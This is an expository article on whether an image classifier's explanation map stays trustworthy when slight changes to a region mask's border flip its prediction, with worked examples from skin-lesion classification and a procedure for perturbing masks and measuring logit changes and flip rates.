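# Can an image classifier's explanation map be trusted if its prediction changes when region borders move slightly?

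## Explanation maps and the region borders they depend on

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. An explanation map, also called a saliency map, attribution map or heatmap, is an image-sized array that scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. People usually view it as a coloured overlay on the image, and mainly use it to check whether the classifier relied on a sensible part of the picture.

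Suppose a segmentation program outlines the lesion in a close-up photograph of skin and blacks out everything around it. A classifier then labels the lesion malignant, and the explanation map highlights the lesion, as a dermatologist would hope. If the outline is redrawn two pixels further in, as a second expert might do, the label changes to benign, even though the patient's skin is the same. It is then unclear whether the dermatologist can still rely on the map. The map may have correctly shown what the classifier used the first time. But it may also have highlighted the lesion because everything else in the picture was black, in which case the dermatologist learns very little from it.

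### What the classifier outputs

The last layer of the network computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A decision rule then turns the probabilities into a label. The simplest rule picks the most probable class. A clinic may instead set a decision threshold and flag every lesion whose probability of malignancy exceeds it.

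Suppose the lesion above has a logit of 1.2 for malignant and 0.9 for benign. With only two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which here is 0.3 and gives a malignant probability of 0.57. If the tighter outline changes the difference to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and at a threshold of 0.5 the label flips. Another lesion's probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.60 when its outline is tightened in the same way. Its label would stay the same, although its probability moved nearly three times as far. At a threshold of 0.4, neither label would have changed. Whether a label flips therefore depends on how far the probability moves and how close to the threshold it started.

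The map explains a single number rather than the label. That number is often the logit of the class the model predicts, as in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026). If the label flips from "malignant" to "benign", software with that default will explain a different class after the change, and the two maps may differ for that reason alone. Anyone comparing them should compute both for the same class.

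### How explanation methods produce a map

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive a class's logit is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the classifier near the given image by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network yields $w$. A pixel's score is the absolute value of its entry in $w$, or the largest absolute value across the channels for a colour image. A high score means that a slight change to the pixel would move the logit a lot, but the linear approximation may not hold for a larger change, such as removing the pixel.

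*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its explanation map from a layer deeper inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of learned filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every cell of each feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, and averages those derivatives into one weight $\alpha_k^c$ per feature map. The explanation map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$, so that only evidence for the class remains. In VGG, one of the networks the paper uses, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels, so the map cannot show which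 side of a two-pixel strip the evidence was on.

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the covered image as

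$$\bar{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + f \odot m$$

where $x$ is the image, $m$ is a mask with ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere, $f$ is the fill (whatever replaces the removed pixels) and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score at each position is the probability for $x$ minus the probability for $\bar{x}$. Someone has to choose the square's size, colour and step; Agarwal and Nguyen used a square 29 pixels wide and moved it three pixels at a time.

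*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among the parts of the input using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. SHAP starts from a base value, the output expected when none of the parts are known. It then adds the parts one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. Suppose the malignant probability is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.6 with the lesion alone, 0.3 with the surrounding skin alone and 0.9 with both. The lesion adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. The skin adds 0.1 or 0.3, so it scores 0.2. The base value plus the two scores equals 0.9. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so for images practitioners usually approximate the average and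 often group pixels into segments first.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), gives each superpixel one score. A superpixel is a small connected group of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm has marked off.

### Where a border enters

**In the input.** Many systems apply a mask to the image before it reaches the classifier. A mask is an array of ones and zeros marking which pixels belong to a region, normally the region of interest, which is the part of the image that experts consider relevant to the label. According to *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), some systems for skin images crop the picture to the lesion or suppress everything outside it, and segmentation errors can carry over into the classifier. A person or a program may draw the outline; *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020)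 compares classification with both kinds of mask.

Moving a border here changes the pixels the classifier receives, so it can change both the prediction and the map. In the opening case, a strip of lesion turned black, and the artificial edge of the black area moved inwards onto different pigment. If the first outline had left a sliver of ordinary skin visible, the natural transition from skin to lesion disappeared too. Any of these changes could have shifted the logits, and we can't tell which one did from the flip alone. Moving the border of a crop can have wider effects, because most classifiers take a fixed input size and software stretches the crop to fit. Moving one side by two pixels therefore slightly rescales everything, including the centre of the lesion.

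A region-based explanation gives one score to each segment of the image instead of one to each pixel. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that LIME's segmentation step determines which regions the later steps can score. For example, one segmentation might group a dark streak at the rim of a lesion with the lesion, while another, run with slightly different settings, groups it with the neighbouring skin. If the streak matters to the classifier, the "skin" segment in the second segmentation gets a high score. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the segments by hand, gives image noise as another reason the segments may shift. These shifts can change the map but not the prediction being explained, because that prediction comes from the whole, undivided image.

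**In the area an ablation removes.** An ablation removes or replaces part of the input and records how the output changes. To test whether the classifier really relied on the lesion, someone might paint over the lesion and see how far the malignant probability falls. If the mask is too tight, a ring of pigment survives and the fall may be too small. If it is too loose, healthy skin goes as well, and the test credits the lesion with whatever the skin contributed. The way of removing pixels can itself shift the output, an effect known as missingness bias. With the input to the original prediction left alone, moving this border changes neither that prediction nor a map that already exists. What it changes is the result of the test, and so the verdict on the map. (Occlusion and SHAP build their maps out of ablations, so for them the shape of the removed area affects the map as well.)

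Teams often use the same mask file for more than one of these purposes. For example, a team may use a lesion mask to black out the skin and then reuse it to decide what to ablate. If they edit the file and rerun everything, the prediction, the map and the test result may all change at once, and they can't tell which change caused which. They can avoid this by keeping a separate copy for each purpose and editing one copy at a time.

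### Ways of moving a border

A border perturbation is a small change to a mask's outline. Dilation grows the mask and erosion shrinks it, both using a small template called a structuring element, such as a pixel and its four direct neighbours. Dilation includes a pixel if the template centred on it touches the mask, and erosion keeps a pixel only if the template centred on it fits entirely inside the mask. *Midsagittal Corpus Callosum Parameterization* (2026) applies one round of each with this five-pixel template to masks of a brain structure, to imitate segmentations that include too much or too little.

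How far a "two-pixel" erosion moves an edge depends on the edge's direction and the template. Two rounds of erosion with the five-pixel template move a horizontal or vertical edge by two pixels but a diagonal one by only about 1.4. With a full three-by-three square as the template, the diagonal edge moves by about 2.8. The region's size matters even more. Taking two pixels off every side removes about 8% of the area of a square 100 pixels wide, but 64% if the square is 10 pixels wide. A useful alternative is to set the change as a fraction of the region's volume, as Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2018) did in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, a study of numerical measurements taken inside tumour outlines. Their procedure dilates or erodes the mask step by step until another full step would overshoot the target, then adds or removes randomly chosen voxels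 (three-dimensional pixels) at the rim to make up the difference.

A shift moves the whole mask sideways without changing its shape or area, so it gains pixels on one side and loses them on the other. *SegCol Challenge* (2024) uses such shifts to imitate a segmentation that has drifted off its target. In the procedure of Zwanenburg and colleagues, "translation" instead means moving the image and the mask together, which imitates a patient lying in a slightly different position and leaves the outline on the same tissue.

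Contour displacement moves different stretches of the outline by different amounts, which is probably closer to how two people disagree. To do this, Zwanenburg and colleagues divide the scan into supervoxels, the three-dimensional version of superpixels, and rebuild the mask from them. The new mask always includes supervoxels that lie at least 90% inside the expert's outline and never includes those less than 20% inside. It includes the rest at random, with a probability equal to their overlap. The new border thus tends to follow visible edges in the scan. They did not test whether the changes also resemble real disagreement between experts, leaving that for a later comparison with multiple outlines of the same tumours.

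### Faithfulness, prediction robustness and map stability

Prediction robustness is the degree to which the model's output stays the same under changes that should not matter. It depends only on the classifier, and one simple measure is the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes under a given perturbation. Map stability is the degree to which the explanation map stays the same under such changes. It depends on both the classifier and the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a stability claim means little unless it names the method.

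Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model used to produce its output. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) set a strict requirement that the map identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. They also point out that a map can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or its preprocessing, regardless of what evidence the model used. A map that looks right to an expert is plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

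These words have no settled meaning in the literature. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that what one work calls robustness another may call stability, or even fidelity, so it helps to check what a given paper measured. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) distinguishes the three much as above, and estimates stability by how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

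A method can easily have one property without another. One that always highlighted the middle of the image would be perfectly stable, and plausible on well-centred lesions, but its maps would contain no information about the model. A map can also be unstable while the prediction is stable. Many networks are piecewise linear, and where two pieces meet, the slope can jump while the output barely changes. A gradient map shows the slope, so it can change abruptly there.

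Writing about language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* an assumption that underlies many tests and links stability to faithfulness: if a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs, a faithful method should explain them similarly. The two versions of the lesion image are similar inputs, but whether their outputs are similar depends on which output we compare. Under this assumption, the two maps for "malignant" should look much alike if we compare the probabilities, 0.57 and 0.45, but they need not if we compare the labels, which are opposites.

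## Does a fragile prediction disqualify its explanation?

If a lesion's label flips when the outline moves by two pixels, a dermatologist might decide to ignore the explanation map altogether. The reasoning behind that decision has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation should hold for all inputs that are the same in every relevant respect.
2. Two images that differ only by a slightly moved region border are the same in every relevant respect.
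3. The classifier's prediction differs between them.
4. So nobody should rely on the explanation.

This argument is about half right. The change in prediction is a good reason not to act on the prediction or assume that the map also applies when the borders are drawn differently. But it is not a reason to think the map misdescribes what the classifier did with the original image.

### Should similar inputs have similar explanations?

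The first premise has support. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives the example of two similar patients with the same diagnosis, who should get similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two arguments for requiring this. One is that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. The other is that people may want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and a simple explanation can stand in for the model only if it doesn't change from one input to the next.

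They also show that popular methods often fail the requirement. In one test, they searched for the tiny change to a photograph of a dog that would most alter its gradient saliency map. The two versions look the same to a person, and the network gave the breed almost the same probability for each (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the maps were very different. Subhash and colleagues point out that a user who wrongly assumes that an explanation also covers a similar input may make a wrong decision.

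However, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's requirement, like the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe, applies only when the prediction barely changes. Neither covers a border change that lowers the malignant probability from 0.95 to 0.60, so neither implies that the maps from before and after that change should agree.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, build this restriction into their definition. They compare pairs $z = \langle x, y \rangle$ of an input and the model's output for it, and require that

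$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta$$

where $X$ is the explanation, $d'$ and $d$ measure distances between pairs and between explanations, and the tolerances depend on the context. They add a converse requirement, that clearly different pairs should get different explanations. A method that met only the first requirement might explain two nearly identical images in the same way even though the model had classified them differently, which would hide the model's weakness from the user.

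A decision tree in *ExSum* (2022) shows why a correct explanation sometimes has to change. The tree first checks whether a certain feature is above 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree will probably use different features. The same explanation for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

So the first premise is plausible if "relevant" means relevant to the model, but false if it means relevant to the patient's diagnosis, because a model can respond to two images differently for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

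### Is a moved border always irrelevant?

The case for the second premise is that the patient's skin is the same under both outlines, and often nobody knows exactly where the outline should go. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) tested a program that outlines skin lesions and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The program scored above 0.90 on 477 of 519 images. That is a good result, but even a score of 0.90 leaves room for the border to move. For a round lesion 100 pixels wide, an outline drawn almost five pixels inside the correct one all the way round would get that score.

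The border of a lesion can itself be evidence. Dermatologists treat an irregular or blurred border as a warning sign for melanoma, so a mask that trims the rim may remove something they would want to look at. If it does, the two masked images differ in a medically relevant way, and a classifier should not ignore the difference. This may be a common problem, since the program's worst errors in *PEFT-MedSAM* involved lesions with low contrast, diffuse borders or unusual shapes, which include some of the lesions whose borders are most informative.

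The argument fails even when the moved strip has no medical meaning. If the prediction changed, the border was relevant to the model. The first premise is plausible if "relevant" means relevant to the model, but on that reading the second premise is false whenever the third is true. One can still criticize the classifier for responding to something it should have ignored, and a map that gave the rim a high score would be evidence for that criticism.

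### Does the prediction really change?

The third premise is empirical and won't hold for every system. *Which Anatomy Matters Under Limited Labels* (2026) tested a system that predicts heart disease from measurements of segmented parts of the heart. The system's performance stayed relatively stable when its masks were slightly eroded or dilated.

That is encouraging, but individual predictions can change even when overall performance does not. Suppose eroding the masks of 200 patients makes eight correct predictions wrong and eight wrong predictions correct. Accuracy stays the same, although 8% of the patients got a different result. Someone deciding whether to rely on one patient's map needs to know whether that patient's prediction changed.

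### Three things "trust" can mean

The conclusion of the argument is also ambiguous. Someone who trusts an explanation map may believe that:

- the map is faithful to what the model did with this image;
- the map also holds for similar images, such as the same lesion with a slightly different outline;
- the map justifies acting on the prediction, for example by removing the lesion.

A simple example shows which of these beliefs a fragile prediction undermines. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from two parts of a masked lesion and calls the lesion malignant if the total is above 1.5. The interior adds 1.0 and a ring along the border adds 0.8, so the total is 1.8 and the prediction is "malignant". If a tighter mask cuts away half of the ring, the ring adds only 0.4, the total falls to 1.4, and the prediction changes to "benign".

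An additive map, which gives each part the amount it added to the classifier's total, is exact for both images. It scores the interior 1.0 and the ring 0.8 in the first image, and 1.0 and 0.4 in the second. In both maps, the scores add up to the classifier's total and the interior ranks first, so the flip gives no reason to doubt that the map shows what the model did. The prediction flipped because the first image's total was only 0.3 above the threshold, so losing more than three eighths of the ring was enough to cross it. With a threshold of 1.3, both predictions would have been "malignant" and the two maps would have been the same.

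The first map gives the interior 1.0, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so the decision depends on the ring. A dermatologist who knows that the outline is uncertain could work out from the map and the threshold that the decision is fragile. Discarding the map because the prediction flipped would lose the best available account of why it flipped.

The map can still mislead readers about similar images. Someone who applied the first map to the tighter outline would wrongly expect a score of 1.8 and a malignant decision. The ranking stays the same, so the map would still correctly show which part contributed most. But its explanation of why the lesion was classified as malignant does not apply to the second image, which the classifier does not label malignant.

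The flip most undermines the belief that the map justifies acting on the prediction. If competent experts could have drawn either outline, whether the patient has surgery may depend on which expert drew it. An exact map doesn't solve this, because it shows how the classifier reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. A prediction that stayed the same under both outlines would remove this worry, but it could still be wrong.

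*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from a stroke classifier run on noisy brain scans, once directly and once after denoising. For one scan, the classifier detected the stroke in one of these runs and missed it in the other. The maps showed differences between the two runs, but the paper states that they establish neither clinical validity nor the cause of the miss.

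An explanation map that shows people how to change an input to get a better decision may have to be unstable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study such explanations in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. Suppose a user can adjust the picture only just enough to pass. The useful advice is then to darken a person who is slightly darker than the background and lighten one who is slightly lighter. This advice has to reverse abruptly where the two are equally bright, although the measured contrast changes smoothly. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can both vary continuously and always point towards a change that works.

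The interior-and-ring example is an easier case for explanation maps than a real network, because its classifier only adds two numbers. In a real network, one region's contribution usually depends on the others, and nobody knows the correct scores in advance. A flipped prediction doesn't show whether the map is faithful, so that has to be judged from other evidence.

### Should a map be more stable than its model?

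Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt whether it is reasonable to demand a robust explanation of a model that isn't robust. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, which matters for some images and not for others. In their view, whether the map should include the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants an exact account of what influenced the output, including the noise. Someone who also wants to understand the thing being classified needs a map that focuses on features the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that such a map may have to be even more robust than the model.

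In the interior-and-ring example, someone debugging the classifier would want the map to include the ring. A researcher studying melanoma might reasonably leave the ring out if its contribution varies with the outline. The remaining score of 1.0 would then no longer account for the malignant decision, so that map should not also be used as a record of how the classifier decided.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, smoothing makes the explanations more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

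Smoothing could do this. Averaging the two exact maps of the lesion gives the interior 1.0 and the ring 0.6. If software showed this average for both outlines, the map would be stable, but its total of 1.6 would be off by 0.2 each time. It would also put the lesion above the threshold under both outlines, hiding the flip in the prediction. Subhash and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which strictly limiting how fast an explanation may change makes it insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that alter the prediction.

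An explanation can sometimes be made both more stable and more faithful. Raw gradients are often noisy, and Subhash and colleagues cite several studies in which averaging explanations over nearby inputs improved both properties. But a user can't see whether a more stable explanation has become more or less faithful. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that existing methods make such trade-offs implicitly: LIME and SHAP are designed to be faithful but are not always robust, while SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM favour robustness and can lack faithfulness. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) proposes measuring an "explanation gap", the difference between a surrogate model's explanations and those of the original model.

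Some researchers are more optimistic about stability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. Schuster and Boge treat consistency as a necessary condition for trust because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare a map with, though they accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness.

Stability can't be the only test, though. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation scores best on this measure. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) repeat the warning in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, where they measure the sensitivity of several methods on handwritten digits. For each method, they look for the small change to the image that would replace the largest share of the top-ranked 20%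 of pixels. A constant map would score 0, the best possible result.

Their own method, Greedy-AS, looks for pixels where small changes can most easily alter the prediction. It scored 0.61, worse than every other method except a random ranking. But when random values replaced the missing pixels, it was the best at finding pixels whose removal lowered the class score and whose insertion raised it. Other methods did better when the missing pixels were filled with black. Even so, the random-fill result clearly shows that an unstable method can do well on a common test of faithfulness.

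In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) found something similar for time series, such as sensor readings. They scored nine explanation methods on six properties and concluded that all the scores, including those for faithfulness and robustness, were independent of one another. The result may not carry over to images, but it gives little support for using stability to measure faithfulness.

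### Can an unreliable network have a reliable explanation?

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, think so. They blame fragile maps mainly on the networks, whose decision boundaries are far from smooth, and not on the explanation methods. In their view a reliable explanation has to be consistent across neighbouring images and also pick out the features that matter for the prediction. Their method, RelEx, makes a set $D$ of noisy copies $x_i$ of the image and looks for a map $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

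$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \log f(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_i \log\bigl(1 - f((1-m) \odot x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the network's probability for the class the map is meant to explain. The first term rewards a map whose highlighted pixels are enough to produce that class in all copies. The second keeps the map small, and the third penalises it if the remaining pixels could also produce the class. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

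RelEx, an explanation method, was tested on adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. When the network saw only the pixels that RelEx highlighted, it again predicted the original class, even for strong attacks. Another test measured whether keeping the highlighted pixels preserved the class score and deleting them destroyed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, RelEx scored 0.94 at the weakest attack strength on an ordinary network, and the next best method scored 0.18.

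These results are impressive, but they mostly concern whether a map still applies to similar images. If a network has misclassified an altered image, a map that recovers the original class shows evidence the network could have used, but not why it gave the wrong answer. Lim and colleagues also used RelEx to explain each of the ten possible classes for the same small images, and every time it found maps that pushed the score close to 1. They take this as a sign that RelEx can extract whatever evidence is present. But finding such maps for all ten classes doesn't by itself show which evidence the network used for the class it chose.

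RelEx may also help less with moved borders than with adversarial examples. A map can exclude misleading detail that an attacker adds, but it can't restore evidence that a tighter mask removes. In the interior-and-ring example, no selection of the remaining pixels would bring the score back above 1.5.

### What the four combinations allow one to conclude

Suppose someone compares two outlines that experts could reasonably have drawn, and computes an explanation map for each, both for the same class. The prediction can stay steady in both label and score, or it can change. The map can also stay steady or change, whether or not the prediction does.

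| | Map steady | Map moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction steady** | If other tests show that the map is faithful, it can be used for both outlines. Stability alone doesn't show this. | Don't use one map for the other outline. The method may be noisy, or the model may have switched to different evidence. |
| **Prediction moves** | Don't act on the prediction. Check whether the map has missed the evidence that changed. | Don't act on the prediction. Each map may still be right about its own image. |

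*SAFARI* (2022) found a strong correlation between the robustness of classifications and that of their explanations, so a prediction and its map should stay steady together fairly often.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019 preprint) defines infidelity as the error in using a map to predict how much a change to the input will alter the output. It proves that if a map is much more sensitive than its model, the map's worst infidelity among nearby inputs can't be small. By this measure, a map that changes sharply while the prediction barely changes must be inaccurate for at least one nearby input.

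An explanation map may correctly show which evidence produced a score even when the prediction is fragile. Suppose a classifier scores a lesion only by its most suspicious spot. Spot A scores 1.00 and spot B scores 0.99, so the output is 1.00. If a tighter mask lowers A to 0.98, B sets the output at 0.99. A gradient map would jump from A to B, correctly showing which spot set the score each time. But it would be a bad guide to the effect of removing A from the first image, which would lower the output by only 0.01 because B would then set the score. SHAP, if a missing spot counts as zero, would give A and B 0.505 and 0.495 before the change and 0.49 and 0.50 after it, so whether the map appears stable here depends on the explanation method.

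When the prediction changes and the map doesn't, the map may be insensitive to the model. Lim and colleagues saw this with existing methods, whose maps stayed the same on attacked images even though they no longer highlighted the relevant features. Schuster and Boge cite a case in which very similar maps accompanied radically different predictions. But in the interior-and-ring example, a display that only ranked the regions would also look the same before and after the flip, and the ranking would be correct. A reader who checked the scores, and not just the order or the colours, would see that the ring's contribution had halved.

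If the map and the prediction both change, the map may be faithfully reflecting a fragile model. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that this is why Greedy-AS was so sensitive, since it is meant to reflect the model's decision boundary. However, the random ranking in their test was even more sensitive, at 0.85, so it helps to check whether the two changes match. They match in the lesion example, where the map's score for the ring and the classifier's total both fall by 0.4.

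## Measuring how a prediction responds when a region border moves

To find out how much a classifier depends on a region border, one can redraw the border slightly, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. This takes only the trained classifier, a set of labelled test images and their masks, so it can come before anyone computes an explanation map. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the mask that prepares the classifier's input, and keep everything else fixed.
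2. Estimate how much reasonable outlines of the same region disagree, and make the perturbations about that large.
3. Dilate the mask, erode it, shift it and displace its contour, each in a separate run.
4. At each step, record the change in the logits, the flip rate and the accuracy.
5. Retrain the classifier on perturbed masks and measure again.

### Choosing the mask

The test should perturb the mask that changes the pixels the classifier receives, such as the mask that blacks out the skin around a lesion. Copies of that mask used for other purposes should stay unchanged, as should the fill and the position of any crop.

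Resolution also matters because many classifiers work on images much smaller than the originals. When a photograph 2,000 pixels wide is reduced to a width of 224, a two-pixel erosion in the original shrinks to less than a quarter of a pixel. The prediction would probably stay the same, but only because the classifier received almost the same input. It therefore helps to state the size of a perturbation in pixels of the image the classifier receives.

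### How large should the change be?

A perturbation should be about as large as the differences between outlines the system might realistically receive. If people draw the masks, the best way to measure these differences is to have several experts outline the same images. If a program draws them, its agreement with expert outlines gives a rough estimate, although this measures the program's mistakes and not the experts' uncertainty.

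The usual measure of agreement is the Dice coefficient, which *PEFT-MedSAM* used for lesion outlines. For two masks $A$ and $B$, it is

$$D = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where the bars count pixels. It equals 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

The same movement in pixels can mean very different Dice values. Suppose the region is a disc of radius $r$, and dilation grows it by $d$ pixels on every side. The original disc lies entirely inside the larger one, so the shared area is $\pi r^2$ and

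$$D = \frac{2r^2}{r^2 + (r+d)^2}$$

When a region's radius grows from 20 to 22, its area rises by a factor of $(22/20)^2 = 1.21$, and Dice is $800/884$, or about 0.905. The same growth of 2 raises the area by only 4% when the radius is 100. The table gives the same calculation for erosion and for a sideways shift.

| Two-pixel change | Area, radius 20 | Dice, radius 20 | Area, radius 100 | Dice, radius 100 |
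|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation | +21% | 0.905 | +4% | 0.980 |
| Erosion | −19% | 0.895 | −4% | 0.980 |
| Shift | unchanged | 0.936 | unchanged | 0.987 |

A tester who knows the typical Dice value can instead solve for the growth, $d = r(\sqrt{2/D - 1} - 1)$. At a Dice of 0.90, the growth is about 2 pixels for the small disc and between 10 and 11 for the large one. Growing every region by two pixels would therefore be a demanding test for small lesions but a very easy one for large lesions.

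Thin structures are even more sensitive to small border shifts. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Across six datasets, the programs' average F1 scores against the reference masks were between 0.73 and 0.77 (for masks, F1 is the same as Dice). Those scores would be poor for a lung, but a program that finds a whole vessel three pixels wide and draws it one pixel too wide on each side scores only 0.75.

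A Dice value also doesn't show where two masks disagree. Two of the images that Yan and colleagues examined both scored about 0.74. Many of the errors in the first ran along the edges of the vessels, while in the second the program had missed more of the thin vessels altogether. Dilation and erosion can imitate the errors in the first image but not those in the second, so it helps to look at some real disagreements before choosing the perturbations.

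### Moving the border in different ways

Erosion removes evidence from the region, dilation adds pixels from outside it, and a shift does both, so they need separate runs. If dilation raises a logit by 0.5 and erosion lowers it by 0.5, the average change is zero even though both changed the logit. Shifts also need several directions, since a dark streak on the left side of a lesion disappears only when the mask moves to the right.

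Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, displace a mask's contour in a way that imitates a person drawing freehand. They extract the contour, sample points along it, and move each point towards or away from the contour's centre by a random distance drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They then fill the new outline to get the perturbed mask. To set the variance, they tried different values on 1,000 image slices, narrowing the range until Dice was within 0.005 of a target of 0.95, 0.90 or 0.85.

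The recipe works best for compact regions. On a long, curved structure such as a blood vessel, a line towards the centre may run along the border rather than across it, so the points should move at right angles to the contour. Closely spaced points that move independently produce a jagged outline that few experts would draw.

Heller and colleagues also made two other kinds of error with the same Dice values. "Choppy" errors move the start and end of each row of the mask independently, and "random" errors flip pixels anywhere in the image. They used all three kinds to damage the training masks of networks that segment the liver in CT scans. One of the networks, U-Net, reached a Dice of 0.913 on the test scans when trained on undamaged masks. When the errors lowered the training masks to a Dice of 0.85, it reached 0.752 with freehand errors, 0.806 with choppy errors and 0.918 with random errors.

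Those numbers don't apply to a classifier whose input mask moves, because the errors were in the networks' training labels. But the numbers do show that errors with the same Dice value can have very different effects. A classifier that tolerates scattered wrong pixels may still be sensitive to a displaced border.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested five families of mask error on Evidence Reset, a method they propose. Their test images come from Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches a land or water background, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Evidence Reset takes a mask of the background and, without changing the image, replaces the network's internal features under that mask with an estimate of what they would be without the misleading background.

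They eroded the mask, dilated it, shifted it, cut holes in it and added false patches outside it. The mildest versions removed or added 10% of the mask's area and the most severe 40%, while the shifts ranged from 2% to 10% of the image's width or height. They measured accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst, such as one type of bird on the "wrong" background. With the correct mask, this was 85.4%. It fell to 80.9% after severe dilation, 78.9% after severe shifts, 76.4% after severe erosion and 70.7% when the mask had large holes. (Elsewhere they report 93.8% for the same method on this dataset, so the differences are probably more informative than the levels.)

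Wang and Lu conclude that a mask that covers slightly too much is generally better than one that covers too little. This makes sense for a mask that marks what to remove, since any background left uncovered can still influence the prediction. But it doesn't necessarily hold for a mask that marks what to keep. A lesion mask that is too loose leaves extra skin in the classifier's input, and that skin may be the misleading evidence the mask was meant to exclude.

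Even their mild errors are large compared with a two-pixel change. Suppose the bird is a disc that fills a fifth of an image 224 pixels wide. Removing 10% of the background mask around it would move the border by about ten pixels. Testing ordinary disagreement between experts would require starting with much smaller errors.

### What to record

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and let $s_i(t)$ be the malignant logit minus the benign logit for image $i$ at perturbation step $t$, with $t = 0$ for the original mask. The logit change is

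$$\Delta_i(t) = s_i(t) - s_i(0)$$

and the flip rate over $n$ images with predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$ is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i(t) \neq \hat{y}_i(0)]$$

The logit change is useful even when no label flips. Its signed average shows whether tighter masks push predictions in one direction, and its average absolute value shows how far predictions typically move. In the opening skin example, $s$ fell by 0.5. If erosion often lowers the logit difference by that much, then at a probability threshold of 0.5, every lesion with a starting difference between 0 and 0.5 is at risk of a label flip, and the tester can count the patients at risk.

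The tester should also count how many correct predictions became wrong and how many wrong ones became correct, because these changes offset each other in the accuracy.

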